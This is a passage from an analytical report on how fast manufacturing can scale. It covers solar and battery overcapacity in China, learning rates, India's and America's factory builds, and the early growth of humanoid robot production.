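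High prices encouraged companies to build many polysilicon plants at once. China's polysilicon capacity grew nearly sevenfold between 2020 and the end of 2024, to 3.2 million tonnes a year, while wafer, cell and module capacity grew a little over fourfold, according to Caixin Global's *The Peril of Excess Solar Power Capacity* (2025). At 2 grams of polysilicon per watt, that is enough for about 1,600 GW of panels a year, more than twice the 753 GW of wafers that Chinese factories made in 2024. The price of polysilicon fell from 65 to 40 yuan per kilogram in 2024.

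The stage with the longest construction times therefore grew fastest once companies committed to it, doubling about every 17 months. Long construction times delay the first new supply, but companies can build dozens of plants in parallel. They also lead companies to build too many plants, because each company orders one while prices are high without knowing how much supply its competitors' unfinished plants will add. Powell and colleagues described this pattern in 2015, after an earlier cycle of shortage and glut.

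Polysilicon plants have also become cheaper to build. The Chinese industry association estimates that a new production line costs 90 million yuan per thousand tonnes of yearly capacity and expects this to fall to 80 million by 2030, according to TaiyangNews' *Chinese Solar Industry To Get Bigger & Better In 2024*. The 90 million yuan figure equals about $12 per kilogram of yearly capacity, or 2.6 cents per watt of yearly panel output.

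### What is a learning rate?

A learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost that goes with each doubling of cumulative production, which is everything the industry has ever made. If the learning rate is L, the cost after n doublings is

cost = starting cost × (1 − L)ⁿ

ITRPV calculates that the inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell by an average of 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments from 1976 to 2025. Cumulative shipments doubled ten times between the end of 2003 and the end of 2025, from about 3.1 GW to 3,178 GW. At that learning rate, this growth would cut the price by 95%.

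The roadmap estimates the learning rate from prices because manufacturers rarely publish their costs, but using prices can distort the estimate. Prices stayed well above the long-run trend during the silicon shortage of the mid-2000s and fell sharply during the glut of 2023 and 2024. The estimated learning rate has risen from 24.9% to 26% in the last two editions. Part of that increase probably reflects manufacturers selling at a loss rather than better production methods.

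### What made modules and batteries cheaper?

The "learning rate" combines every reason why prices fell, including research, larger factories, cheaper materials and lower profits, as well as the experience its name suggests. Kavlak and colleagues (2018), cited by Ayres and Gilmanova, estimate that more efficient cells account for about 23% of past falls in module costs.

Polysilicon fell in price, and modules used less of it per watt. At the $23 per kilogram in Powell and colleagues' model and the 5.6 grams per watt of 2015, polysilicon cost about 13 cents per watt of module. At 40 yuan per kilogram and 2.1 grams per watt, it costs just over 1 cent. The saving of nearly 12 cents is about 15% of the difference between the American model's price of $0.85 per watt in 2014 and the market price of $0.09 in 2025. Some of this saving overlaps with the efficiency gains, since more efficient cells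 need less silicon per watt.

Cheaper factories had a limited effect on module prices. In 2014, building and maintaining the factory accounted for 22% of the price, or $0.19 per watt, including the return that investors required. Even if that cost had fallen to zero, it would have explained only a quarter of the price fall. The IEA now estimates that plant and equipment account for 15% to 25% of the cost of making a solar module and 10% to 20% for a battery. Materials, components, energy and labour make up most of the rest.

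Jäger-Waldau gives a learning rate of 18% for lithium-ion battery packs. Barwick and colleagues estimate a rate of about 9% for individual battery makers. Their estimate is lower because it counts only what a company learns from its own production, which explained less than half of the fall in battery costs. A forecast that production experience alone will cut costs by 18% or 26% per doubling is therefore probably too optimistic, unless research and materials improve at the same pace as before.

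### How did falling costs and growth reinforce each other?

Several improvements made both the product and the factory cheaper. A more efficient cell, for example, spreads the cost of glass, frames and labour over more watts and raises the capacity of every machine that handles it. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and larger orders encouraged manufacturers to build bigger plants and equipment makers to improve their machines.

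Falling prices allowed output to grow much faster than spending. Factories made 46 GW of modules in 2014, which would have been worth about $39 billion at the American model's price. In 2025 manufacturers shipped 706 GW, worth about $64 billion at the year-end price. Volume grew about fifteenfold, or 28% a year, while its value grew by only about 60%, or less than 5% a year. If the price had not fallen, customers and governments would have had to spend $600 billion to buy the same amount in 2025.

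The process depends on buyers responding to lower prices. If a price cut of 26% attracts few new customers, production doesn't double again soon, and costs fall more slowly. Subsidies kept solar sales growing until panels were cheap enough for many customers to buy without subsidies.

### Why doesn't a learning rate set the speed?

A learning rate is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production, so how quickly prices fall also depends on how long each doubling takes. Batteries had a lower learning rate than solar modules (18% against 26%), but their price fell faster. Battery packs became 89% cheaper in the ten years to 2020, while solar panels took 15 years, from 2004 to 2019, to become 91% cheaper. At an 18% learning rate, an 89% fall takes 11 doublings, so cumulative battery production must have doubled about every 11 months. Solar needed only eight doublings,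 but each took almost two years.

If output grows at a steady rate for long enough, cumulative production doubles as often as yearly output. At solar's average of one doubling every 2.75 years, a 26% learning rate lowers prices by about 10% a year. When output stops growing, cumulative production still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If manufacturers kept shipping 706 GW a year, the next doubling would take four and a half years and the one after that nine. At the same learning rate, prices would fall by about 6% a year during the first of those doublings and about 3% a year during the second.

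## What happened when capacity outran demand?

Solar manufacturers have twice built far more factories than they needed, first around 2011 and again from 2023. Both times prices collapsed, manufacturers lost money and expansion slowed sharply. World capacity kept growing through the first bust, and by late 2026 there was little sign that it had fallen much in the second. Battery makers had even more spare capacity than solar companies in 2024, but the largest of them stayed very profitable.

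### The first bust, 2011 to 2013

World module output grew by an average of 78% a year from 2006 to 2011 and then by only 4% a year until 2013, according to EIA's *Global solar photovoltaic manufacturing production slows in recent years* (2015). Companies had expanded to supply European buyers, whose subsidies were shrinking. Exporting also became harder because the United States put duties on Chinese modules and the largest Chinese manufacturers agreed to minimum prices and limits on shipments to Europe.

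Suntech defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013. The number of Chinese cell and module makers fell from 300 to fewer than 100. In the five years after the end of 2008, the number of German solar companies fell from 62 to 40, and their workforce shrank from 32,000 to 11,000.

World module capacity still rose slightly. Many of the companies that disappeared were small, and a bankrupt company's factories can keep running under a new owner. Shunfeng, another Chinese company, bought Suntech's main business, for example. The number of failed companies is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity an industry has lost.

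The slump ended when China's feed-in tariff created a large home market. Output grew by 15% in 2014 and 36% in 2015.

### The second bust, from 2023

Prices began to fall in the last quarter of 2023, starting with polysilicon and spreading to wafers, cells and modules. Wei (2026), in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* ("Investors bet on the bottom of the solar cycle as losses pass 30 billion yuan"), explains that companies had been expanding rapidly since 2020, and their new plants kept opening after growth in installations had slowed. Manufacturers were already losing money in 2024, even though installations rose by 29% that year.

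Solar module prices in China fell by more than 60% from their early 2023 level, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026). By 2025 the average international price was below 9 US cents per watt. Masson, who leads the IEA PVPS survey, said in PV Tech's *The industry is producing more than it can install* that the industry was selling its products below cost.

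Estimates of the early losses vary. Masson calculated that the ten largest Chinese companies had lost "ten billion" in 18 months. He presumably meant dollars, since the top four lost $1.54 billion in the first half of 2025 alone. pv magazine puts the losses of Chinese module producers since early 2024 at nearly $5 billion. The estimates may differ partly because some of the largest companies also make polysilicon and wafers, whose prices also fell steeply.

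In 2026 sales fell as well. China replaced fixed payments for solar electricity with competitive auctions in June 2025, which made new projects less profitable. It installed 110.8 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than in the same period of 2025. According to *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026), the IEA expects the world to add 11% less renewable capacity overall in 2026 than in 2025, which would end a run of 21 record years.

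Of 22 listed Chinese companies in the main solar supply chain, 19 lost money in those nine months. Together the 22 lost 31.4 billion yuan, or about $4.6 billion. According to the newspaper *Securities Daily*, eight of the largest lost a combined 27.7 billion yuan on sales of 256.6 billion, or about 11 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales. Polysilicon makers did worst. Daqo lost 2.01 billion yuan, more than its total sales of 1.95 billion.

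The losses were concentrated in the stages from polysilicon to modules. Wei also counted 99 listed solar companies of all kinds, including makers of inverters, which convert a panel's direct current to alternating current for the grid. Together, the 99 companies nearly broke even.

Most of the large manufacturers lost less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Jinko's loss shrank from 1.73 billion yuan to 290 million. Aiko reported a profit of 45 million yuan, but without one-off items it would have lost 25 million. Its back-contact modules sell abroad for 10% to 50% more than ordinary ones, and one investment manager told *Securities Daily* that the reported profit showed Aiko's pricing power.

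### Has capacity fallen?

Companies cut production much more than capacity. Lu (2026), in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* ("Six solar giants lose 25 billion yuan in three quarters"), reports the Chinese silicon association's forecast that polysilicon plants would make 105,000 tonnes in October 2026, running at about 35% of capacity. That implies a total capacity of about 3.6 million tonnes a year, compared with 3.2 million at the end of 2024. The two totals may not cover exactly the same plants, but they show no sign of a large reduction.

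Even the production cuts were expected to reduce stocks only slowly. The association forecast output of about 84,000 tonnes in November and demand of about 90,000. Companies held 587,000 tonnes at the end of October, enough for about 280 GW of panels at 2.1 grams per watt. At 6,000 tonnes a month, using up that stockpile would take about eight years.

Factories stay open during a glut because closing them wouldn't recover most of the money spent on them. If the price of a module covers cash costs such as materials, wages and electricity, the owner loses less by running the line than by stopping it, even when the price doesn't cover depreciation. Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026) reports that TCL Zhonghuan, a large wafer maker, described prices in late 2026 as staying close to cash costs. Longi lost 1.03 billion yuan in the third quarter, but its operations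 brought in 2.35 billion yuan of cash.

Debt may eventually force some plants to close. By September 2026, Longi had lost money for 12 quarters in a row, and its liabilities had grown from 57% to 67% of its assets. Five of Wei's 22 companies were above 80%, and one owed more than it owned. Some financial institutions expect more companies to leave in the first half of 2027, as loans from the last building boom come due.

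Investment reacted much faster than existing capacity. Spending on solar factories more than halved in 2024, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*. China's investment in all clean-technology factories fell from $189 billion in 2023 to $60 billion in 2025, according to the Clean Investment Monitor. But the IEA's world total fell by only about a tenth. For both to be right, other countries would have had to increase their investment by more than $100 billion, so the two organisations probably count different things.

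### The campaign against "involution"

"Involution" is the usual translation of *neijuan*, a Chinese word for competition in which everyone tries harder and nobody gains. In industry it mainly means price wars. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes a change in official priorities from expanding capacity to disciplining the market.

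The first of the campaign's two main tools is a shared method for calculating costs, because regulators can't punish a company for selling below cost unless they can establish what its costs are. Zhang Weilan (2026) reports in *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales* that in August 2026 eight leading polysilicon makers promised not to sell any solar product below the cost calculated by this method, even when bidding for contracts.

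The government's other tool is a set of three mandatory standards that take effect on 1 January 2027. They limit the energy that polysilicon and wafer plants may use and set minimum efficiencies for modules and inverters. Analysts at the brokerage Huatai Securities expect the standards to speed up closures. JA Solar's managers told investors that capacity and products that fail the standards will gradually leave the market around the end of 2026.

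Price floors can work against closures because a higher price helps every producer, including those with the least efficient plants, to stay in business. The energy standards avoid this problem because they shut out a plant that fails them even if it is profitable. They also hurt companies that built early and can't afford to upgrade.

The campaign had achieved little by late 2026. Polysilicon prices rose by nearly 30% over 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar Market Faces Pressure; Long-Term Growth Intact*, but by September 2026 they were below average production costs. In July some ordinary modules in China sold for less than 0.70 yuan (about 10 US cents) per watt, according to the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. Prices rose in August, but managers at Tongwei, the company with the largest losses, told investors in September that the oversupply had not eased noticeably. Two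 months after their pledge, eight large polysilicon makers met again, in private, to discuss below-cost sales and production cuts (*Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply*, 2026).

### Why did the largest battery makers stay profitable?

In 2024 the world's battery-cell factories could make more than three times what customers bought, according to the IEA, while solar factories could make a little over twice what their customers bought. Idle capacity alone does not seem to explain losses, since CATL, the world's largest battery maker, had an operating margin of 18% in 2025 even though batteries had more excess capacity than solar.

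Growing demand from electric vehicles is one likely reason, and grid storage also took up some of the spare cell capacity. Uses other than vehicles accounted for up to 0.5 TWh of batteries in 2025, about three-quarters of what the whole industry made in 2022.

Solar panels are also easier to substitute for one another than battery cells are. Analysts at the investment bank CICC, cited in *Securities Daily*, say that solar manufacturers made much the same products for a decade, with only a small gap between the leaders and everyone else. A carmaker designs a model around particular cells and has to be confident they won't catch fire, so it can't easily switch to another supplier with spare capacity. This gives a supplier like CATL some protection from price wars.

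Companies further up the battery supply chain had less protection. Many Chinese makers of cathode materials lost money in 2025. Their products are more alike, and they sell to a few very large customers. CATL probably benefits from their overcapacity, since it buys the materials.

Battery makers might not stay profitable. Battery pack prices fell by about 30% between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 50% for solar modules. Solar companies have moved into storage in search of better margins. Jinko delivered 4.5 GWh of storage systems in the first nine months of 2026. *China's solar slump deepens, raising warning signs for energy storage* (Huang, 2026) reports that investors are watching for solar's problems to spread to storage and electric vehicles.

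### What ended the booms?

Both solar booms ended because buyers stopped increasing their purchases fast enough, prices fell and investors stopped paying for new plants, not because companies couldn't build factories any faster. In 2012 manufacturers left more than a third of their module capacity unused. In 2026 the makers of solar manufacturing equipment were short of orders. Profits at one of them, Maxwell, fell from 134 million yuan in the second quarter to 34 million in the third. Wei points out that equipment makers can't grow when polysilicon and wafer companies aren't expanding.

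This makes capacity a risky measure to use as a benchmark, because it keeps growing for a year or two after the demand for it has weakened. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024, module capacity doubled every 1.9 years. Solar output over the three years from 2022 to 2025, when those factories should have been in use, doubled only every 2.5 years. (The 2025 figure counts cells rather than modules.)

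Output is a safer measure than capacity, though it can also exceed demand for a while. In 2024, factories made 125 GW more solar modules than people installed. Some of these were in transit, but Masson says many went into stock. Forecasters who use output should check it against installations or, for robots, against the number that customers have put to work.

### Is overbuilding waste or the price of speed?

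There is a good argument that an industry can't double every two years without building more than it needs. Even a Chinese factory takes about a year to open, so a company that waits for orders before it builds will have nothing to sell when they arrive and will lose customers to competitors that built early. Nobody knows next year's demand, so if every company builds ahead, the industry will sometimes build too much.

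The solar data partly support this. The table compares capacity at the end of each year with output in that year and the next. A figure of 100% in the last column means that the next year's output would have needed all the capacity in place at the end of the year.

| Module capacity at the end of | Share used that year | Share needed for next year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 61% | 105% |
| 2011 | 70% | 70% |
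| 2012 | 63% | 69% |
| 2014 | 68% | 93% |
| 2020 | 55% | 74% |
| 2022 | 53% | 85% |
| 2023 | 56% | 66% |
| 2024 | 52% | 62% (cells) |

The industry needed most or all of its 2010 and 2022 factories within a year, though at the time it seemed to have far too many. Utilisation was a poor warning of trouble, since it was higher in 2011, when the first bust began, than in any other year in the table. The lines that bust left idle also became useful, since the factories standing at the end of 2014 could have made everything the industry produced in 2015.

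Building ahead for the next year's production explains much less of the capacity added in 2023. If factories run at 85% of capacity, the industry needed about 854 GW of capacity to make 2024's modules. It already had 717 GW at the end of 2022, so another 137 GW would have been enough, but companies added 386 GW.

The solar industry's excess capacity would cost roughly $65 billion to $100 billion to build at Chinese prices, counting every stage of production. The industry had about 1,400 GW of capacity at the end of 2024. Making 2025's output at 85% utilisation would have taken between 830 GW and 1,030 GW, depending on whether one counts modules shipped or cells made. By comparison, the halving of module prices since 2023 saved buyers about $64 billion on the modules shipped in 2025. Part of that saving came from cheaper production, so manufacturers did not bear all of it.

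Low prices also brought in new customers. pv magazine reports that 39 countries installed at least 1 GW of solar in 2025, up from 33 the year before, and that cheap imported modules drove almost all of the growth in Pakistan. Some of these places might otherwise have waited years for solar power. Shareholders, banks and local governments in China paid for much of the overbuilding that lowered prices. An industry whose investors expect to bear such losses themselves, without state-backed credit, would probably build more cautiously and grow more slowly.

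Surplus factories speed up later growth only if that growth comes before the factories are obsolete. After 2013, growth came within two years. This time the wait could be much longer. According to a forecast in TaiyangNews, the world will install about 655 GW of solar in 2026 and only 684 GW in 2035. The 2035 figure is less than half of what the module factories standing at the end of 2024 could make in a year.

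## Have other countries matched China's pace?

India and the United States have expanded solar module assembly as fast as China ever did. Battery manufacturing is growing faster in Europe and America than in China, though from a small base, and new battery plants outside China take years to reach full output. No country has matched China in wafers, polysilicon, battery materials or factory equipment.

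### India's module boom

India's module capacity grew from 2.3 GW in 2014 to about 225 GW in October 2026, according to an official factsheet quoted in Prokerala's *India's solar manufacturing capacity surges nearly 100-fold to 225 GW since 2014* (2026). Capacity therefore doubled about every 1.8 years.

The table shows government figures alongside those of the consultancy Mercom. The 2020 and March 2025 module figures come from LSE's *Lessons from financing green industrial policy India* (2026), the end-of-2025 figure from Tiwari and Tiwari's *India’s PV Manufacturing & Its Strategic Inflection Points* (2026), and the March 2026 figure from PIB, the government's press office. The latest cell figure comes from IANS's *India’s solar module manufacturing capacity crosses 200 GW* (2026), the March 2026 figure from News On AIR (2026), and the earlier ones from Down To Earth's *India’s solar PV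 manufacturing capacity hits 100 GW*. Mercom's totals and yearly additions come from TaiyangNews' *India’s Solar Module Capacity Reached 210 GW In 2025* and Gupta's *India adds 50.6 GW of solar module and 9.7 GW of cell* (2026).

| India (GW a year) | Modules, government | Modules, Mercom | Cells, government | Cells, Mercom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2.3 | – | under 1.2 | – |
| 2020 | 15 | – | – | – |
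| End of 2024 | – | 91 | – | 18 |
| March 2025 | 74 | – | 25 | – |
| End of 2025 | 144 | 210 | – | 27 |
| March 2026 | 172 | – | 27 | – |
| June 2026 | – | 262 | – | 37 |
| October–November 2026 | 225 | – | 45 | – |

Government module totals are lower than Mercom's because they cover only factories on an official list. India's module capacity doubled in about ten months during 2025 by Mercom's count, and just as fast in the year to March 2026 by the government's. The world took four years to make a similar jump, from 94 GW in 2015 to 219 GW in 2019. Indian companies had an easier task because they could buy standard machines for a mature product.

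India's solar cell capacity doubled in the 18 months to June 2026, according to Mercom, but was still only a seventh of its module capacity. India had about 2 GW of wafer capacity.

### Import barriers and incentives

India's government has protected its solar manufacturers from foreign competition. Since 2021 it has kept an Approved List of Models and Manufacturers, which steers solar developers towards Indian-made modules, and in 2022 it put import duties of 40% on modules and 25% on cells. IEEFA's *Assessing overcapacity risk in India’s solar PV manufacturing market* (2026) estimates that between the 2022 and 2025 financial years a module factory could earn back its cost in one and a half to two years.

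The government also offered about $2.8 billion through its production-linked incentive scheme. The scheme pays manufacturers for what they sell, with higher rates for efficient modules and local materials. Companies won awards in 2021 and 2023. IEEFA's *Assessing the effectiveness of India's solar production-linked incentive scheme* (2025) shows how much of the promised capacity was running by June 2025.

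| Stage | Awarded (GW) | Operating (GW) | Share operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 24.1 | 3.3 | 14% |
| Ingots and wafers | 40.9 | 4.0 | 10% |
| Cells | 48.3 | 10.5 | 22% |
| Modules | 48.3 | 28.3 | 59% |

Even these figures are too high for the early stages of manufacturing. The 3.3 GW in the polysilicon row comes from a factory owned by the American company First Solar, which makes thin-film panels and uses no polysilicon. The same factory accounts for most of the wafer row.

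Import barriers probably expanded module assembly more than the incentives did. Factories outside the incentive scheme accounted for 61% of the module capacity added between 2022 and June 2025, and IEEFA puts the payments at only 5% to 10% of production costs.

Cell makers had much less protection. The approved list didn't cover cells until June 2026, and some projects are exempt until the end of the year. Meanwhile the price of imported cells fell from 12 cents per watt to 3 cents, which undercut anyone planning an Indian cell factory.

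The early stages are also slower and more expensive to build. IEEFA estimates that a module factory costs $16 million to $18 million per GW and takes 8 to 15 months to open. A cell factory costs $53 million to $74 million per GW. An ingot and wafer plant costs $74 million to $106 million per GW and takes 18 to 24 months. The module and cell costs are close to or below the Chinese costs given earlier, although the estimates may not cover the same buildings and equipment.

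### How much of India's growth depends on China?

India imports nearly all its polysilicon, more than 90% of its wafers and more than 60% of its cells, according to figures from the government think tank NITI Aayog reported in Down To Earth. Tiwari and Tiwari estimate that it also imports more than 90% of its high-end solar machinery. Most solar machinery comes from China.

Manufacturers need people who know how to install the machines. India gave Chinese nationals about 2,000 visas in 2024, down from 200,000 in 2019, and manufacturers told IEEFA that the shortage of Chinese technicians delayed their factories. The government introduced faster visa approvals in August 2024, but by then Chinese equipment makers were short of money and could spare fewer engineers.

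Because India relies on foreign machines, its record isn't independent evidence of how fast a country can build a solar industry from nothing. Much of that industry already existed in China. A country can still grow fast with foreign machines. China's own solar companies started with American and European equipment and replaced it later.

India, like China, has overcapacity. Its module factories were running at 35% to 40% of capacity in mid-2026, while manufacturers say they need 50% to 65% to be viable. Indian modules cost about 15 cents per watt in March 2026, 50% more than Chinese ones, so exports can absorb little of the surplus. The United States took 97% of India's module exports in the 2026 financial year. Preliminary American tariffs have since "effectively closed" that market, according to Rhodium Group's *Solar Manufacturing in Asia at a Crossroads* (2026).

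### The United States

The US Congress passed large tax credits for clean-energy manufacturers in 2022. IEEFA calculates that total support can exceed 15 to 20 cents per watt, well above the world price of a finished module. According to the solar trade association, American module capacity passed 50 GW in early 2025, about five times its 2022 level. Capacity therefore doubled roughly every 13 months.

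Cell production followed later, as in India. The manufacturer T1 Energy had sales of $250 million in the second quarter of 2026 but was still building its 2.1 GW cell factory (Ojha, 2026, *T1 Energy reports US$250 million Q2 sales*). Wafer production outside China is even rarer. An expert at Germany's Fraunhofer solar institute told the broadcaster DW that China makes about 99% of the world's wafers and sometimes sells them below cost, which makes it "nearly impossible" for newcomers to compete on price.

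Tesla has announced by far the most ambitious American plan. Its job advertisements set a goal of 100 GW of American manufacturing capacity, covering every stage from the raw materials up, by the end of 2028, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Its formal applications are smaller and later:

- In August 2026 Tesla filed plans for a $10.1 billion factory near Houston, which it hopes to build by 2028 and operate by 2029 (Cirrone (2026), in *Tesla files plans for proposed $10.1B Texas solar manufacturing plant*). In October the county approved up to 35 years of tax breaks, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's $10B solar factory could get 35 years of tax breaks*.
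- In November it applied for a tax break on a $3.1 billion polysilicon plant, planned for 2030 (Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *Tesla plans US$3.1 billion polysilicon facility in Texas by 2030*).

At the American costs that Ayres and Gilmanova give, $10.1 billion would pay for about 35 GW of wafer, cell and module capacity, and $3.1 billion for enough polysilicon for about 42 GW. Both are well short of 100 GW, so to reach that figure Tesla would have to build much more cheaply than other American companies or build at more sites.

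Tesla also needs Chinese machines. It was seeking equipment worth an estimated $2.9 billion from Chinese suppliers, including Maxwell, the largest maker of the printers that put metal contacts on cells. The ten leading suppliers of cell-making equipment are all Chinese, according to Invezz's *China in talks to restrict solar equipment exports to US* (2026). The article reported in April that Chinese officials were discussing limits on exports of this equipment to the US. The Chinese government has since blocked Maxwell's exports of high-end equipment to Tesla, according to New York Times sources cited in Newsquawk's *Chinese government has blocked exports of high-end solar manufacturing equipment* (2026).

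### Battery factories in Europe and America

At 2025 growth rates, battery-cell capacity doubles every 1.7 years in the European Union and the United States and every three years in China. But the IEA's figures imply that China added at least 640 GWh of capacity that year, while the EU and the United States each added 80 to 95 GWh.

Asian companies own much of the new capacity outside China. Chinese producers supplied more than half of the EU's electric-car batteries in 2025, almost double their share in 2023, partly from local plants such as CATL's in Germany. If companies finish every project they have announced, China's share of world battery capacity will fall from 84% in 2025 to 71% in 2030, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *Tracking Global Clean Technology Investment*. China's 92% share of solar-cell capacity will hardly change.

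Some of those battery projects won't happen. In 2025 companies cancelled 19 American factories for electric vehicles and their supply chain, worth $22 billion, after the government weakened support for electric cars. They announced only $21 billion of new manufacturing investment that year.

### Why do new battery plants take years to fill?

The IEA finds that most battery plants can take more than five years after they start operating to get close to their nominal output. In 2025, for example, North American companies owned more than 35% of nameplate battery capacity in the United States, excluding joint ventures with Asian producers, but made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year.

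Yield, the share of cells good enough to sell, is a large part of the problem. Chinese factories average well over 90%, according to the IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026), while new producers often scrap far more cells than they can afford to. A plant with a 60% yield uses 50% more material for each good cell than a plant with a 90% yield.

Raising the yield takes experienced workers who can work out why a batch failed, and equipment makers close enough to fix the machines. Europe and America are short of both, so even experienced Asian companies take longer to reach full output there than at home, which is expensive. LG Energy Solution, a Korean battery maker that has invested heavily in North America, reported an operating profit of more than $400 million in 2024, but it would have lost about $650 million without American tax credits.

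A simple model shows how much slow ramp-ups reduce output. Suppose capacity grows at a steady continuous rate g, and each plant's output rises in a straight line from zero to its nameplate level over R years. The industry's output, as a share of its capacity, is then

(1 − e^(−gR)) / (gR)

If capacity grows by 50% a year and new factories take one year to ramp up, the industry produces 82% of its nameplate capacity. If they take five years, it produces only 43%, and output runs about two years behind capacity, although both double equally often once growth is steady. A forecaster who counts new European battery factories at full capacity would therefore overestimate their likely output by more than a factor of two, even if customers wanted every cell.

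### Northvolt

Northvolt, a Swedish start-up, was Europe's best-known attempt to create its own large battery maker. It produced its first cell at its factory in northern Sweden at the end of 2021 and planned to make up to 60 GWh a year there. Production fell far behind schedule, and in 2024 BMW cancelled an order worth €2 billion. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States that November, with about $5.8 billion of debt, and for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. The IEA reports that the truck maker Scania, which had struggled to get enough cells from Northvolt, bought one of its divisions.

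Northvolt ran out of money and filed for bankruptcy in the United States less than three years after producing its first cell, sooner than most battery plants approach full output. Its failure shows how dangerous a slow ramp-up is for a company that relies on borrowed money and has no profitable older factories. One bankruptcy doesn't show that Europe can't make batteries, and European capacity grew by half in the year Northvolt collapsed.

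### China's export controls

Since 2023 China has restricted exports of key battery components. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on cathode and anode materials, the compounds used to make cathodes, and components for lithium iron phosphate batteries. The new rules also cover production machinery and technology, so they could stop other countries both from buying Chinese materials and from building their own plants.

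The government then paused the October rules for one year, until November 2026, so the wider controls now apply unless Beijing has extended the pause.

Battery makers outside China would struggle without Chinese supplies. More than 70% of electric vehicles built outside China rely on Chinese batteries or components. Factories outside China make almost no lithium iron phosphate cathode material, although companies in the United States switched more than 50 GWh of battery capacity towards that chemistry in 2025.

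### Is the rest harder to copy, or just less profitable?

Other countries have copied solar module assembly within a few years, mostly with Chinese machines. They have done much worse at the earlier stages of production. Wafer capacity outside China doubled only every 6.4 years between 2010 and 2024.

This could mean wafers are much harder to make, but companies also had little reason to try while Chinese wafers were cheap and plentiful. India's experience with cells suggests incentives explain part of the gap. Its cell capacity grew by about half in 2025 and by another third in the first half of 2026, as the rule requiring Indian-made cells approached.

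Wafers will provide another test, because India proposes to require locally made ones from June 2028. IEEFA expects projects with confirmed funding to bring Indian wafer capacity almost level with demand by the 2030 financial year. Capacity would then have grown from about 2 GW to tens of gigawatts in under four years, faster than China's grew after 2010. IEEFA expects little Indian polysilicon before 2030 under any scenario.

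Protection is less likely to solve the shortage of skilled workers and equipment makers. A government can guarantee that a factory has customers, but the staff still have to learn how to run it, and China can refuse to sell the machines.

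## Can robot production grow in the same way?

Humanoid robot production is growing faster than solar manufacturing did even in its early boom, but very few humanoids are made so far, and most buyers don't yet want them for manual work. Suppliers currently make enough parts for at most about ten times the number of humanoids likely to be built in 2026. Beyond that, production can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest parts.

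### How many robots do factories make now?

Denain and Rivière estimate the 2025 output of five kinds of robot and calculate doubling times from the trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Output, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months (about 8 years) |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

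The doubling times average about three years, close to solar's, but they range from six months to eight years. The newest products grow fastest. Output of quadrupeds, four-legged robots used mainly for inspection, security and surveillance, rose from a few thousand a year to 81,000. Chinese makers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90% and now sell basic models for about $1,600.

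Robotic arms are a much older product that companies were already making in large numbers in the 1990s. Newer figures show slightly faster growth. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). The installed stock reached 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would double only every ten years.

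China accounted for all of the growth in 2025, installing 354,000 industrial robots, up 20%. The federation's earlier release, *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), gives a world total of 542,076 for 2024, so installations outside China stayed at about 247,000. The federation expects growth of only 5% to 10% a year through 2029 even in China, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

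Sales of robots that work outside factories are growing at about solar's pace. Sales of professional service robots, which do jobs such as moving goods and cleaning floors, rose by 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). At that rate, sales would double every 3.2 years. Nearly half of these robots went into transport and logistics.

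### Is the humanoid boom real?

Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoid robots, because companies make so few and most go to research or marketing. The trend is still some evidence that production can grow quickly, because manufacturers have achieved it without highly automated production lines or specialised supply chains, which they could build if demand justified them.

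The boom continued in 2026, though nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies have shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* agrees with Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025. Fortune (2026) cites a lower count by the research firm Omdia. CNMRA and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) report higher counts from a Chinese industry alliance, which includes only Chinese companies.

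| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| Omdia | over 13,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Chinese industry alliance | about 20,000 | over 30,000 |
| International Federation of Robotics | about 7,000 | – |

The federation's number is low because it includes only humanoids taller than 140 cm that companies sold for commercial or professional use, not for research or entertainment.

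Counts of humanoid shipments differ far more in level than in trend. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that shipments in the first half of the year had risen by nearly 300%, doubling about every six months. Companies shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) ("Global humanoid shipments pass 16,000 in the third quarter"), bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. If the fourth quarter matches the third, companies will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. That would be 3.4 times the 2025 figure, a doubling about every seven months.

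Market forecasters expect growth to slow considerably. IDC (2026) predicts shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030. To reach that from 54,000, shipments would have to double every 15 months. According to a report on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026), the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone in 2030, excluding robots that companies make for their own use.

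### Who is buying humanoids?

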